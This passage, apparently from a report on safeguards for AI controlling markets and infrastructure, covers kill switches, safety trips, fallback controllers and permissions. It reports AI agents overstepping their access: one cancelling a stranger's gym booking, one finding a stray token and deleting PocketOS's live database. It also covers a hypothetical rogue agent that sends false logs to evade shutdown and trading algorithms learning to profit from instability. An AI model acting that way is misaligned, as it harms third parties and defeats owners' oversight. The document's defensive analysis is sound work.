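Trading halts have a similar weakness, because a single-stock halt depends on how fast the price moves. If a large company's shares fall steadily by 1 per cent a minute, their price stays only about 2.5 per cent below the five-minute average, well inside the 5 per cent band. They could lose 10 per cent in ten minutes without triggering a halt. An algorithm that profited from falling prices and had learned where the bands were would have an incentive to push the price down slowly. If the magnet effect is real, it might also profit by selling first, pushing the price towards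 the edge of the band, and buying back from traders who rushed to sell. Neither Mizuta nor Byrd tested this, but it requires no more skill than spoofing.

### The Bank of England's warnings

Jonathan Hall, an outside member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, brought the two framings into financial regulation in a May 2024 speech, *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024). He distinguished *model failure*, in which a model doesn't do what its designers asked, from *misspecification*, in which they asked for the wrong thing. He said explicitly that he was describing a possible future and had seen nothing of the kind in current markets.

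Hall imagined two trading algorithms. The first, "Val", estimates what assets are worth and trades when prices differ from its estimates. It might be so brittle that a tiny change in prices would switch its advice from buying to selling, and a human manager could not easily tell an error from a real insight. If Val did well, money would flow to similar models, which might all react to a shock in the same way. Hall, who had started as a trader in the 1990s, compared this with Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with Nobel prizewinners among its founders that nearly collapsed in 1998.

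"Flo" predicts what other traders will do. It might learn that instability offers the biggest profits, and so make shocks worse. This incentive could stay hidden on ordinary days. Human traders can have the same incentive, and regulators deal with it through rules on market abuse. Hall therefore suggested training Flo on the rule book. He added that testers would have to check whether it valued compliance itself or only avoiding detection.

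Hall wanted every such algorithm to have internal stop limits, human oversight and a kill switch. These would limit the damage from Val's errors. They are less convincing for Flo, because an algorithm that makes money in a crisis doesn't hit a loss limit, and its owner may not want to turn it off. Hall seems to have recognised this, since he also proposed stress tests that search for hidden incentives to amplify shocks.

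The committee adopted much of this reasoning in April 2025 in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus*, which warned that models might learn that they profit more in periods of stress and act to make such periods more likely. Models might also collude or manipulate prices without their managers intending or knowing it. The Bank did not think autonomous trading models were widely used yet. In its latest survey of British financial firms, 55 per cent of AI uses involved some automated decision-making, but firms described only 2 per cent as fully autonomous.

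### What regulators have done since

In October 2025, Hall told members of Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that time, according to the reporter Les Commons in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. Parliament's Treasury Committee accused the Bank of a "wait-and-see" approach and recommended stress tests specific to AI. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank rejected the charge in April 2026 and said it was already simulating herding, in which many AI agents make the same trades at once.

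Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, went further in June. She said that existing rules were not written with autonomous agents in mind and that a person could not realistically approve everything these agents do, according to FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*. *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤*, in the Hong Kong business newspaper 信報財經新聞 (2026), reports that the Bank is also working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. They are studying whether AI agents herd, and whether new automatic halts or kill switches should limit or stop trading across the market if faulty models cause a crash.

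If AI agents supply most of the offers to buy, a market-wide kill switch that turned them all off in a falling market would remove those offers, much as the firms' own stops did in 2010. The switch would also need some visible sign of trouble to trigger it, so it would not stop algorithms from colluding in a calm market.

In November 2026, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) said that recent incidents had further shown how hard it is to align and control both single agents and groups of them. The Bank now treats control of the agents as a problem in its own right, alongside herding, but its work on trading agents so far consists mainly of research, simulations and warnings. There may still be time, since human traders interviewed by St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts*, expect to keep their jobs for a while, partly because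 of the risk of rogue agents. They have an interest in that forecast, but it agrees with what the Bank found in 2025.

### Limits on loss and detectors of disorder

| Safeguard | Runaway software, as at Knight | Quiet collusion or small-scale manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Market-wide halt | Acts only if the whole index falls | Nothing to detect |
| Single-stock halt | Pauses stocks that move quickly | Nothing to detect |
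| Limit on each order | Blocks very large or badly priced orders, but may pass millions of small ones | Nothing to detect |
| Limit on total position | Caps the firm's exposure | Caps the scale, but doesn't reveal the behaviour |
| Kill function | Works once someone notices | Works only if someone has another reason to be suspicious |

Only the limit on total position caps a firm's losses even if nobody notices that something is wrong. If a broker lets an algorithm hold at most $50 million of shares, a 20 per cent fall in their price costs at most $10 million, whether the algorithm bought them because of a bug, a false signal or a flawed objective. The limit must count both completed trades and waiting orders, and the algorithm must not be able to change it. If the algorithm sells borrowed shares, whose price can rise without limit, the broker also needs to stop trading when losses reach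 a set amount.

Such a limit protects the firm and its broker much better than it protects the market. If 82 firms run similar algorithms and each sells its $50 million at the same time, they sell $4.1 billion in total, as much as the program that set off the flash crash. Each firm's orders would still pass its broker's check. Trading halts are more useful here because they respond to the combined effect, whichever firm or fault caused it.

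Nothing in the table would expose collusion, so regulators would have to look for it directly. They could use Dou and colleagues' method of putting copies of firms' algorithms in a simulated market, forcing one to trade more aggressively, and seeing whether the others punish it. This would reveal collusion by the strategic route but not collusion caused by the learning flaw, because in that case the others don't respond. To detect the second kind, regulators would have to compare the algorithms' profits with those expected under competition, which nobody knows with much precision in a real market.

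## Safety trips, fallback controllers and switching the AI off

Physical equipment keeps changing after a stop, unlike the price on an exchange, which stays where it is while trading is halted. A heater stays hot for hours after its fuel valve closes, and when one power line disconnects, its current moves to the neighbouring lines. Engineers who design a stop for a plant or a grid therefore also have to decide what takes over afterwards.

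### Relays and safety trips

The protective relays on a power line read its current and voltage through small transformers that scale them down. A relay opens its circuit breaker only after a reading has stayed beyond the relay's setting for some time, and the delay usually depends on how bad the reading is. One standard curve for excess current gives the delay in seconds as

t = 0.14k / ((I/Iₛ)^0.02 − 1)

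where I is the current, Iₛ is the setting and k is a multiplier that engineers choose for each relay. With k = 1, the breaker opens after about 10 seconds at twice the setting and after 3 seconds at ten times the setting. Engineers give the smallest k to the relays nearest a likely fault, so the closest breaker opens first and the rest of the grid stays connected.

A plant's safety trip consists of sensors, a small dedicated computer and a device the computer controls, such as a fuel valve. A heater might have three thermometers on the metal of its tubes, and the computer would cut the fuel when any two read above the limit. A single faulty thermometer then can't block the trip by reading low or stop production by reading high. Compressed air holds the valve open against a spring, so a loss of air or power also closes it. After a trip, the normal controller can't reopen the valve until a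 person resets it.

Engineers keep the safety trip separate from normal control, partly so that one drifting thermometer can't both cause a control error and disable the trip. Separation also keeps changes to the controller from affecting the trip. Engineers retune controllers often, and an owner might replace an AI model several times a year. If the trip ran on the same computer, each replacement would be a reason to retest the trip.

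### Handing over to a simpler controller

A trip stops production, so owners usually want something milder to act first. A *fallback controller* is a simple, tested controller that takes over when a more complex one leaves the operating envelope. The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and his colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. A complex controller normally runs the process. A monitor checks that controller's commands and the state of the process, and hands over to the simple controller if the process gets too close to a limit. Engineers have to verify the monitor and the simple controller, but not the complex one.

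The monitor must hand over while the simple controller can still recover. For the heater, a cautious margin is

margin = r × (Δ + d)

where r is the fastest rate at which the metal can heat up, Δ is the time between checks and d is the time the simple controller needs to stop the rise. Suppose that the trip acts at 650°C, r is 3 degrees a minute, the monitor checks every minute and the simple controller needs 4 minutes. The margin is then 15 degrees, so the monitor has to hand over at 635°C.

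The guarantee holds only if the metal can never heat faster than r. An engineer might set r at 3 degrees a minute because past records show no faster heating. But if the AI also controls the oil flow, it could raise the fuel and cut the oil together, and perhaps heat the metal at 6 degrees a minute. A faulty AI might do this once by accident, while an optimiser might do it regularly if doing so raised its score. Engineers therefore need to calculate r from the worst combination of commands the AI can send.

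### Google's cooling systems

Google used a similar design in its data centres. In 2016, Google and its AI company DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings, but operators found that following its recommendations took too much effort. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a new version that was sending the commands itself by August 2018. Every five minutes it read thousands of sensors, predicted the energy use of many combinations of settings, and chose the combination with the lowest predicted use that met its safety limits. It discarded any action if its predictions about that action were too uncertain.

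The data centre's local control system then checked the chosen command against its own limits. If the AI still broke a limit, control passed automatically to a neutral state, gradually enough to avoid sudden changes. Conventional rules ran the cooling whenever the AI was off, and operators could take over at any time. Gamble and Gao report that energy savings grew from 12 per cent at launch to about 30 per cent after nine months. Google gave up some savings by confining the AI to a narrow range of settings.

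Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, describe a later system in much more detail. They tested it with the building-services company Trane at a university and at a complex with shops, flats and a clinic. The controller's score at each five-minute step was simply

r = −(energy used by the cooling plant)

Judged by this score alone, the best policy would be to switch the cooling off. Everything else the owners wanted had to go into 59 limits on the controller's commands and 24 limits on later sensor readings. The system therefore had a mild and deliberate version of the heater's problem, since the score left out most of what mattered and the limits had to cover it.

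Limits on commands were easy to guarantee, because the controller only considered combinations that met them, up to 100,000 at each step. Limits on later readings depended on predictions. Ten neural networks predicted each reading, and the controller kept an action only if

μ + σ ≤ u

where μ is the average prediction, σ is the spread among the ten networks and u is the limit. Suppose that the water must stay at or below 45°F (about 7°C) and the average prediction is 44.5. The controller may take the action if the spread is 0.3 but not if it is 0.8. When no action passed, or a reading broke its limit by more than a tolerated amount, the building went back to its old rule-based controller. A person at Trane then had to flip a switch before the AI could resume.

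The AI and the old controller ran each site on alternate days for three months. The AI used about 9 per cent less energy at one site and 13 per cent less at the other, and it kept readings within their limits about as often as the old controller did. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) accepts these trials as evidence but notes that they were two field experiments, not a lasting, widespread deployment. The survey doesn't count the data-centre system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because it found no public primary source showing that it was. The data-centre system's safeguards would have been equally suitable whether or not it used reinforcement learning.

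The limits were harder to write than to enforce. Building managers could easily recognise a bad situation, but Luo and colleagues found it very difficult to list them all in advance. Some limits also contradicted each other and left the AI with no permitted action. The team relaxed several limits after noticing that the old controller had done things those limits forbade. This was a sensible test because it relied on the old controller's record, not on what would have improved the AI's score.

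### The chemical plant's safeguards

A learning controller has moved two valves on a purification tower at the ENEOS Materials plant since 2022. To prepare for a malfunction, the engineers checked how the AI would have acted during past problems and planned what staff would do if it failed, according to Yokogawa (2022). The control system could also work with the plant's emergency shut-off devices. Yokogawa later reported that the controller coped with outdoor temperatures that varied by about 40°C over the year. A manager at the plant told Control Global that it has since run through regular shutdowns and maintenance without problems caused by the model.

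The staff interviewed in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* say they had no worries, because the plant had safety instruments and they could always stop the AI. But one recalls that operators phoned several times during the first 35 days to ask whether they were allowed to stop it. They were nervous because it was moving the valves in ways they had never thought of. An operator who has to phone for permission may lose several minutes, so owners should tell operators beforehand that they can stop the AI whenever they are unsure.

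The fallback at ENEOS also depends on people, because conventional controllers had never managed those two valves well and operators have to adjust them by hand when the AI is off. After more than four years of AI control, some operators may have had little practice at this unless the plant schedules it. None of these accounts describes an interlock having to stop the AI, so the four years are much better evidence for the controller than for the safeguards around it.

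### Keeping the stop out of the AI's reach

A safety trip or fallback controller works against both a faulty AI and one with the wrong goal if the AI can't alter the safeguard, the safeguard has its own sensors, its limits cover the harm in question, and it acts before the harm occurs.

In 2017, intruders got into the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia using software that investigators later named Triton, which shows that attackers can reach even a separate safety system. The controllers shut the plant down, and the investigation that followed uncovered the intrusion. Designers should therefore make it possible to change a trip's program only at the equipment itself, for example by turning a physical key. The AI's network can receive readings from the trip but should have no way to send changes back. The same rule should apply to the trip's limits and the switches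 that bypass it for testing, since a capable optimiser might otherwise change them to raise its score.

The cooling trials show why the stop needs its own sensors. At one site, the 45°F limit applied to a master sensor in the shared water pipe. The sensors inside the chillers, the machines that cool the water, read about 2 degrees higher. The AI learned that it could set a chiller to 47°F and still get a reading of 45°F in the pipe. Luo and colleagues present this as a useful discovery, and it broke no limit. But if the master sensor was the inaccurate one, the water was really at 47°F, and a safety trip connected to the same sensor would have missed the error too. The AI had learned which reading determined whether an action was acceptable, with no intention of deceiving anyone.

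### Harm inside the envelope

No trip responds to damage that occurs within its limits. For slow stretching of hot steel, engineers often use the Larson–Miller relation,

log₁₀ t = P/T − 20

where t is the life of the tube in hours, T is the metal's temperature in kelvins and P depends on the steel and the stress on it. Suppose the heater's tubes would last 100,000 hours, or about 11 years, at 600°C. At 620°C they would last about 27,500 hours, or just over 3 years. An AI that held the metal at 620°C would ruin the tubes three times faster without ever reaching the fallback's 635°C or the trip's 650°C.

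Engineers can guard against this harm by limiting accumulated wear as well as temperature. A separate counter would divide the hours spent at each temperature by the tube's life at that temperature and add up the results. A month at 600°C uses about 0.7 per cent of the tube's life, and a month at 620°C uses about 2.7 per cent. If the owner allowed 1 per cent a month, the counter would reach its limit after less than 12 days at 620°C. If the counter had its own thermometers on the hottest tubes, it would work whether the cause was a bad thermometer in the AI's controls or a score that left out wear.

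Repeated needless trips are another such harm. Each one may be harmless on its own, but repeatedly heating and cooling a heater strains the metal, and staff who lose patience may raise the limit or bypass the trip. The cooling system had a rule to prevent a similar problem, which stopped its chillers from turning on and off more than once every two hours. A refinery could require the AI to stay disconnected after, say, its third trip in a month, until engineers found the cause. If a flawed score rewarded the AI for shutdowns, it would then have far fewer chances to cause them.

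Wear can also spread through a whole industry before anyone sets a limit on it. Fortune (2026) reports that AI's volatile power demand is damaging equipment in the data centres that run it. According to a person involved in financing such sites, some are available only about 80 per cent of the time. The damage comes from the way AI uses electricity, not from an AI's goals.

### How disconnections blacked out Spain and Portugal

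Cutting the fuel makes a heater safe, but a grid has no equivalent, because people depend on its power and equipment that disconnects to protect itself can make conditions worse for everything still connected. Such disconnections worsened conditions in mainland Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, during the most severe European blackout in more than 20 years. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of Europe's transmission operators, published the findings of a 49-member expert panel. The panel found no single cause, and none of the causes it lists involves AI.

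The problem was high voltage. Alternating current involves *reactive power*, which flows back and forth between equipment without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and equipment that supplies it, such as a lightly loaded power line, raises the voltage. Many of the Spanish generators were absorbing reactive power, so each one that disconnected raised the voltage for the rest.

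The times below come from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), except for the last, which Digital Substation gives.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Generators producing 355 megawatts disconnect in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 megawatts disconnect in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 megawatts disconnect across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | The frequency falls, and Spain and Portugal lose step with the rest of the continent |
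| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |
| 12:33:29 | Full blackout |

In such a cascade, each disconnection can trigger the next by raising the voltage. As a made-up example, suppose relays disconnect five generators at 436, 438, 440, 442 and 444 kilovolts, and a disturbance raises the voltage to 436. If each disconnection adds 1 kilovolt, only the first generator disconnects, and the voltage settles at 437. If each adds 3, the first disconnection raises the voltage to 439, which disconnects the second generator. That raises it to 442, which disconnects the third and fourth, and the fifth soon follows, even though every relay has worked as its owner set it.

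Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its main network, compared with 420 in Portugal, which left little margin below the level at which generators disconnect. The panel also found that many protection settings differed from the requirements or didn't suit the wider system. According to Digital Substation, all the operators' calculations that morning showed that the grid met the N-1 rule, but one loss still led to the next.

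When the frequency fell, both countries' defence plans also disconnected consumers automatically, a safeguard designed to restore the balance between generation and demand. The panel concluded that this couldn't stop a blackout caused by high voltage. Disconnecting consumers lightens the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage further. Operators had coils that lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power, but they switched them by hand. About 58 per cent of the coils' capacity was connected at 12:32, and there was no time to connect the rest.

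Disconnecting large electricity consumers can also cause problems. In December 2022, a transformer failed in west Texas and nearly 400 sites, including data centres and cryptocurrency miners, dropped off the grid without warning. Carrier Management (2025) reports that this left almost 1,700 megawatts of surplus power, about 5 per cent of demand. Many data centres switch to their own generators at the first sign of a problem on the grid. Quartz (2026) describes a similar event in Fairfax County, Virginia, where data centres all switched at once and the grid operator had to act quickly to prevent widespread blackouts. As with the trading firms that switched off their programs in 2010, each owner took a sensible precaution, but the combined effect was bad for everyone.

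An owner of AI-controlled batteries could easily repeat this mistake. If 200 batteries run the same AI and each disconnects when its monitor detects an abnormal voltage, all 200 may disconnect in the same second. A better fallback would keep each battery connected under a simple controller that helps correct the voltage, and would disconnect it only if the battery itself was in danger. Under the misalignment framing, an AI that has no authority to open a breaker might still push the voltage past the point at which other companies' relays open their breakers. Limits on such an AI should therefore account for those companies' protection settings as well as the equipment it controls.

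Restarting after a stop also needs practice. In October 2026, Spain's competition regulator warned that the process for restoring the country's electricity supply had never been fully tested (González, 2026, *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*). The regulator wants the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, to exercise more control over the power stations responsible for the restart.

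### Montana's abandoned shutdown rule

Switching off an AI can mean removing its control over the equipment or shutting down the model itself. The operators at Google and ENEOS could remove the AI's control within their own sites. One American state nearly made this a legal duty.

The Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) originally applied to critical infrastructure that an AI controls in whole or in part. It would have required the company using the AI to be able to disable that control and "revert to human control within a reasonable amount of time", to consider what a full shutdown might disrupt, and to maintain and test a way of running the facility without the AI. The bill set no specific time limit, and a reasonable time would differ greatly between a heater and a power line. But together these duties covered much of what the cooling trials and the Iberian blackout suggest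 a shutdown plan needs, and they would have been useful against both a faulty AI and one with the wrong goal.

Legislators removed the shutdown duty by amendment, and the governor signed the rest in April 2025 as part of a "Right to Compute Act" that mainly restricts the government's power to regulate computing. Montana Legislature's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), the section that became law, requires only a reasonable risk management policy that considers a recognised framework. A plan a company has prepared under federal requirements also counts. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025) adds that the law covers only AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", a term the law doesn't define further.

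The policy is due after the company deploys the AI. By then engineers will have decided whether the AI can access the safety trip and whether anyone can run the plant without the AI. A careful company might well include a tested shutdown in its policy, but the law doesn't require it to.

### Why the authorities could not quickly pull the plug

Shutting down the model itself is harder, particularly if its developer won't or can't do it. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) says there is no single button because powerful AI systems run on many computers at once. According to DW, a switch proposed by the American congressman Ted Lieu would be a set of technical steps that a company takes to disable or slow down its own model. Frazier's *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026) criticizes lawmakers for not making clear who would use such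 switches, when, or what they would turn off.

Colgan, Bradley and colleagues conclude in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University study from October 2026, that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could legally cut the electricity quickly, although doing so seems a simpler last resort. They place it last in a series of six responses.

| Response | Who would act | Why it might fail |
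|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem | Developer or company using the AI | The AI conceals its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| Disconnect it from networks and cancel its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | The AI has accounts that nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on computers the developer doesn't control |
| Shut down the data centre | Its operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
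| Force network companies to cut it off | Internet and data-centre companies | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| Cut the grid supply | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the AI uses computers abroad |

In the study's hypothetical example, a medium-sized firm licenses and modifies a model, then runs it as an agent on rented computers. The agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, and sends the firm false logs. The model's original developer has no control over the agent. Colgan and colleagues chose a moderately dangerous system because they think officials might quickly set legal obstacles aside if civilisation were threatened. In this case, a firm that refused to act would probably face a court order. Cutting the grid supply would be a weak backstop, because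 backup generators kept data centres running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection.

Colgan and colleagues describe four ways the earlier responses could fail: the developer is unwilling to act, the developer is unable to act, the AI has turned its own credentials and monitoring against its owner, or nobody can agree in time that it is out of control. They stress that a capable system could cause all four by deceiving or pressuring people. Multiplying the chances of the four failures would therefore be the same mistake as multiplying the failure rates of the heater's protective layers. Their argument depends heavily on the misalignment framing, since they exclude ordinary system failures, arguing that these have an owner whom the authorities can order to act.

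The study is a legal and institutional analysis, and nobody has tested its conclusion by trying to cut off a real system. It also excludes any AI that could move to other computers faster than officials could issue an order, and argues that cutting the power probably wouldn't work against one. Within those limits its diagnosis is convincing, especially its point that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop an AI and neglect how to carry out that decision.

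A refinery owner has an easier task than the government, because the owner can disconnect the AI from the fuel valve without finding the AI's computers or going to court. The owner still needs something else to run the heater. If one model ran hundreds of plants from a distant data centre, shutting down that data centre would leave them all without their usual controller at once. Plants with a tested fallback could keep running, but the others might have to trip together.

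## Permissions: what the AI may read, write and change

Owners use permissions to decide in advance which data an AI receives and which commands the equipment accepts from it. If an owner never connects the AI to the fuel valve, for example, there is no need for a plan to disconnect it. Security engineers follow the rule of *least privilege*, which means giving a system only the access its task needs. The rule is much older than today's AI, and it works against careless staff, faulty software and intruders. It also works against an AI with the wrong goal, although such an AI may still do harm with the access it has.

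### Six kinds of permission

An owner can find most of the access rules they are likely to need in the December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners and the May 2026 guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners.

| Permission | How it works | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | The AI receives measurements but can't send commands | CISA gives the example of a maintenance predictor that can only read plant data |
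| One-way transfer | The plant sends data out, and nothing comes back by the same route | CISA: push data out "without granting persistent inbound access"; use one-way transfer to business networks |
| List of allowed commands | The equipment ignores anything not on the list | Australian Signals Directorate: keep an approved list of tools and versions and check it regularly; add lists of forbidden actions |
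| Limits on size and rate | A device rejects settings that are too high, too low or too sudden | CISA: set safe operating bounds for devices, and use safety thresholds to bring in a person where AI changes control logic |
| Approval for each request | A separate program checks the AI's authority every time | Australian Signals Directorate: use one central decision point, and issue temporary credentials for high-impact actions |
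| Human sign-off | A person approves the action before it happens | Australian Signals Directorate: require it for high-impact actions, such as system resets and deleting critical records |

Checking each request matters because some systems check an agent's authority only at start-up and reuse the result. In one of the Australian Signals Directorate's fictional examples, an attacker takes over a scheduling tool connected to a customer-support agent. The agent keeps relying on its old authorisation, and the attacker reaches customers' accounts through the agent.

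The check should also cover the permissions of whoever asked for the action. In another of the directorate's examples, an agent that installs software updates can write to every file. Someone outside the authorised IT group asks it to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the logs. It had permission to delete them, even though the person who asked did not. On a grid, a trainee who isn't allowed to change a voltage should not be able to do so by asking an AI that is allowed to.

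The May guidance also limits an agent's power over its own permissions. Designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. Agents should not be able to change their own privileges or write to the logs, and a person should have to approve any request to delete a log.

The guidance suggests that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes. This is a weaker safeguard against misalignment than against malfunction, because copies of one model that share a wrong goal might all approve the same bad command. For high-stakes actions, the guidance adds a human approver, whose reliability is a separate problem.

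Read-only access also carries some risk. Georgia Tech's *GT Cybersecurity Expert Helping to Chart the Future of AI* (2026) reports that Saman Zonouz's laboratory has shown in several studies that false or manipulated data can trick AI systems. One-way transfer protects the plant from intruders on the AI's network, but it doesn't protect the AI from false readings. An owner should also consider how the AI could use the data it reads. For example, the heater's controller doesn't need to know when the safety trip will be tested, and it could learn to exploit that schedule.

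### A voltage controller with growing authority

Suppose an electricity distributor uses an AI to choose the voltage at a substation every 15 minutes. Customers' equipment is safe between 95 and 105 per cent of the nominal voltage. The company scores the AI only on how little energy is lost in the lines. For the same power, a higher voltage means a smaller loss, and going from 100 to 103 per cent of nominal cuts the loss by 5.7 per cent.

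At first the AI only advises an operator, who enters the settings by hand. Later the company lets it write settings between 97 and 103, in steps of at most half a point. A small device with its own voltmeter sits between the AI and the transformer and enforces both limits. Finally, the company lets the AI adjust the limits too, because demand changes with the seasons.

| The AI's authority | If its voltmeter reads 6 points low | If it seeks only low losses |
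|---|---|---|
| Recommends settings | It recommends raising the voltage by 6 points when the voltage is already right, and an operator who looks at the same meter may agree | It always recommends 105, and might leave out a forecast that would make the operator refuse |
| Writes settings within fixed limits | It raises the voltage to 103 over about 90 minutes, and keeps it there until someone repairs the meter | It raises the voltage to 103 and keeps it there for good |
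| Changes the limits as well | It raises the upper limit because of the same false reading | It raises the upper limit because every increase cuts losses |

Fixed limits work well under both framings. In the second row, the voltage stops at 103 whether the meter or the score is at fault, and nobody has to find out which first. The slow rate of change also gives operators more than an hour to notice. But the company has to accept running at 103 permanently, not just occasionally.

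The limits stop protecting anyone once the AI can change them. Moving the upper limit from 103 to 105 cuts losses by another 3.8 per cent, so an AI that seeks low losses has an incentive to keep raising it. With the faulty AI, one false reading now causes the bad command and also removes the limit that would have blocked it. Only equipment with settings the AI can't change, such as customers' own protective relays, would still provide some protection.

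The first row is less safe than it looks, because the operator who takes the AI's advice can usually do far more than the AI. An AI without access to the limits can still recommend that the operator widen them. *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), a briefing from a working group of control-system suppliers, gives a fictional example in which an operator follows his AI assistant's advice on how much power an electric-car charging station may draw. The forecast behind the advice is wrong, the chargers overload their line, and the area loses power.

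Jim's assistant malfunctioned, but an assistant rewarded for selling more electricity to drivers could have given the same advice. The fictional investigators conclude that checks against live grid data would have warned Jim sooner. Those checks would be just as useful with an assistant that had the wrong goal, as long as the data reached Jim without passing through the assistant.

### Permitted steps that combine

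The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents may chain tools or actions in ways nobody anticipated. Suppose the voltage AI is also allowed to switch on a bank of capacitors, which raises the voltage, and to discharge a battery near the far end of the line, with a separate limit on each action.

| Action | Permitted? | Voltage at the far end of the line |
|---|---|---|
| Set the substation to 103 | Yes | 103 |
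| Switch on the capacitors | Yes | 105 |
| Discharge the battery at full power | Yes | 106.5 |

Each of the three commands passes its own checks, but together they push customers' voltage above the safe limit of 105. If a faulty AI left each device at its maximum for 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all three would be at maximum together for about an hour a year. An AI scored on line losses could hold all three there every day until the battery ran out, because a higher voltage and a nearby source of power both reduce those losses.

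The company can prevent this by limiting the result as well as the commands. It could measure the voltage at the far end of the line and block any further increase once it reached 104, whichever device the AI used. That works when engineers know which result to measure. Limiting the result is much harder with a language-model agent that can send messages, edit files and order spare parts, because no single meter shows the combined effect of these actions.

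### The gym's missing check

In August 2026, Australian journalists reported that an AI agent had removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list. A man named Andrew had asked the agent, which used the open-source OpenClaw software and Anthropic's Claude model, to book a popular class. According to The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*, the gym's booking service checked whether users were allowed to book or join a waiting list, but not whether a place they cancelled was their own. The agent found this gap and removed the person at the top of the list, which moved Andrew from fourth to third.

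Andrew told the agent to undo the change, but it couldn't. Putting the stranger back meant joining the list on someone else's behalf, and the service did check for that.

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) called the case an example of specification gaming. It recommended that a person review and approve what agents do, particularly when the agents deal with other companies' services or affect other users.

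Accounts differ on how far Andrew prompted the cancellation. The Next Web reports that it came before he asked to move up the list, but Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) puts his request first. The security researcher Florian Roth argued that the gym offered no legitimate way to do what Andrew had asked. The agent described the cancellation as a test.

The evidence still fits goal pursuit better than malfunction. The agent's message to Andrew shows that the agent knew the place belonged to someone else, and it accurately describes what the agent had done. The message doesn't suggest any aim beyond getting him into the class. The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026), in *AI Genie in the Wild*, expects AI to find and exploit whatever vulnerabilities exist.

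Grids and plants could easily have the same gap. Engineers think carefully about who may start a pump or close a breaker, but perhaps less about who may cancel an alarm, release a maintenance lock or withdraw another power station's reserve. A list of allowed commands should restrict commands that remove a protection as strictly as commands that move equipment.

### Agents that deleted working systems

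A clear recent example of excessive access comes from PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that on 24 April 2026 a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's live database and the backups stored with it. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that the company was down for 30 hours.

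The agent had been doing a routine job in a test environment when its login details failed to match. Notebookcheck reports that it decided, without asking, to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, and searched for an access token that would let it. According to PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, it found one in an unrelated file. The token was meant for managing web addresses, but it could also delete live data, and the hosting company didn't ask for confirmation.

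The OECD's entry describes the deletion as a mistake caused by misinterpreting the task. That is probably right about the result, because destroying the live database did not help with the task. But when the agent searched for a token, it was competently pursuing its assigned task beyond the access it had for it. The case therefore supports both explanations, since the agent misjudged the consequences but chose its means in pursuit of its goal. Most of the evidence comes from Crane, who had reason to be angry with his suppliers.

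In practice, an AI has the permissions of every credential it can find, including those its owner never meant to grant. A token limited to web addresses would have stopped the deletion whether the cause was malfunction or misalignment. Backups stored elsewhere would have made the deletion much easier to reverse, though they would not have prevented it.

The other case is disputed. In December 2025, a tool that Amazon's cloud customers use to track their costs stopped working in one region of mainland China. According to The Decoder's summary of a Financial Times report, Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, caused the 13-hour outage when it decided to delete and recreate the system. Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls", and that any developer tool or manual action could have led to the same problem.

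Both accounts can be true. In the Financial Times article *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, employees said Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers who used them. The engineer had broader permissions than expected, and no second person had to approve the deletion. The wrong permissions made the deletion possible, and according to the newspaper, the agent chose to carry it out.

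The published evidence doesn't show whether the agent made that choice by mistake or in pursuit of a goal. Deleting and rebuilding a system is sometimes a sensible repair. The agent may not have known that customers were using the system, or it may have given the interruption no weight. Only a record of what the agent had read and planned could show which explanation is right, but Amazon could correct the access controls without knowing.

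### The suppliers' bright line

The suppliers' briefing proposes "bright-line criteria" for AI in critical infrastructure. The International Society of Automation convened the group behind it, whose members came from companies such as Honeywell and Schneider Electric, but the briefing is not the society's official position. The briefing supports research by Tim Roxey, a former security chief at NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid.

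The proposal separates generative AI, such as language models, from other machine learning. It also ranks systems by how much harm their failure could do.

| Importance of the system | Generative AI | Other machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Highest: for example, failure could cause a cascading blackout | Guides the operator but takes no action alone | May act alone, even in advanced safety systems |
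| Medium | Recommends actions; the operator decides | May act alone |
| Lowest | May take limited actions alone | May act alone |

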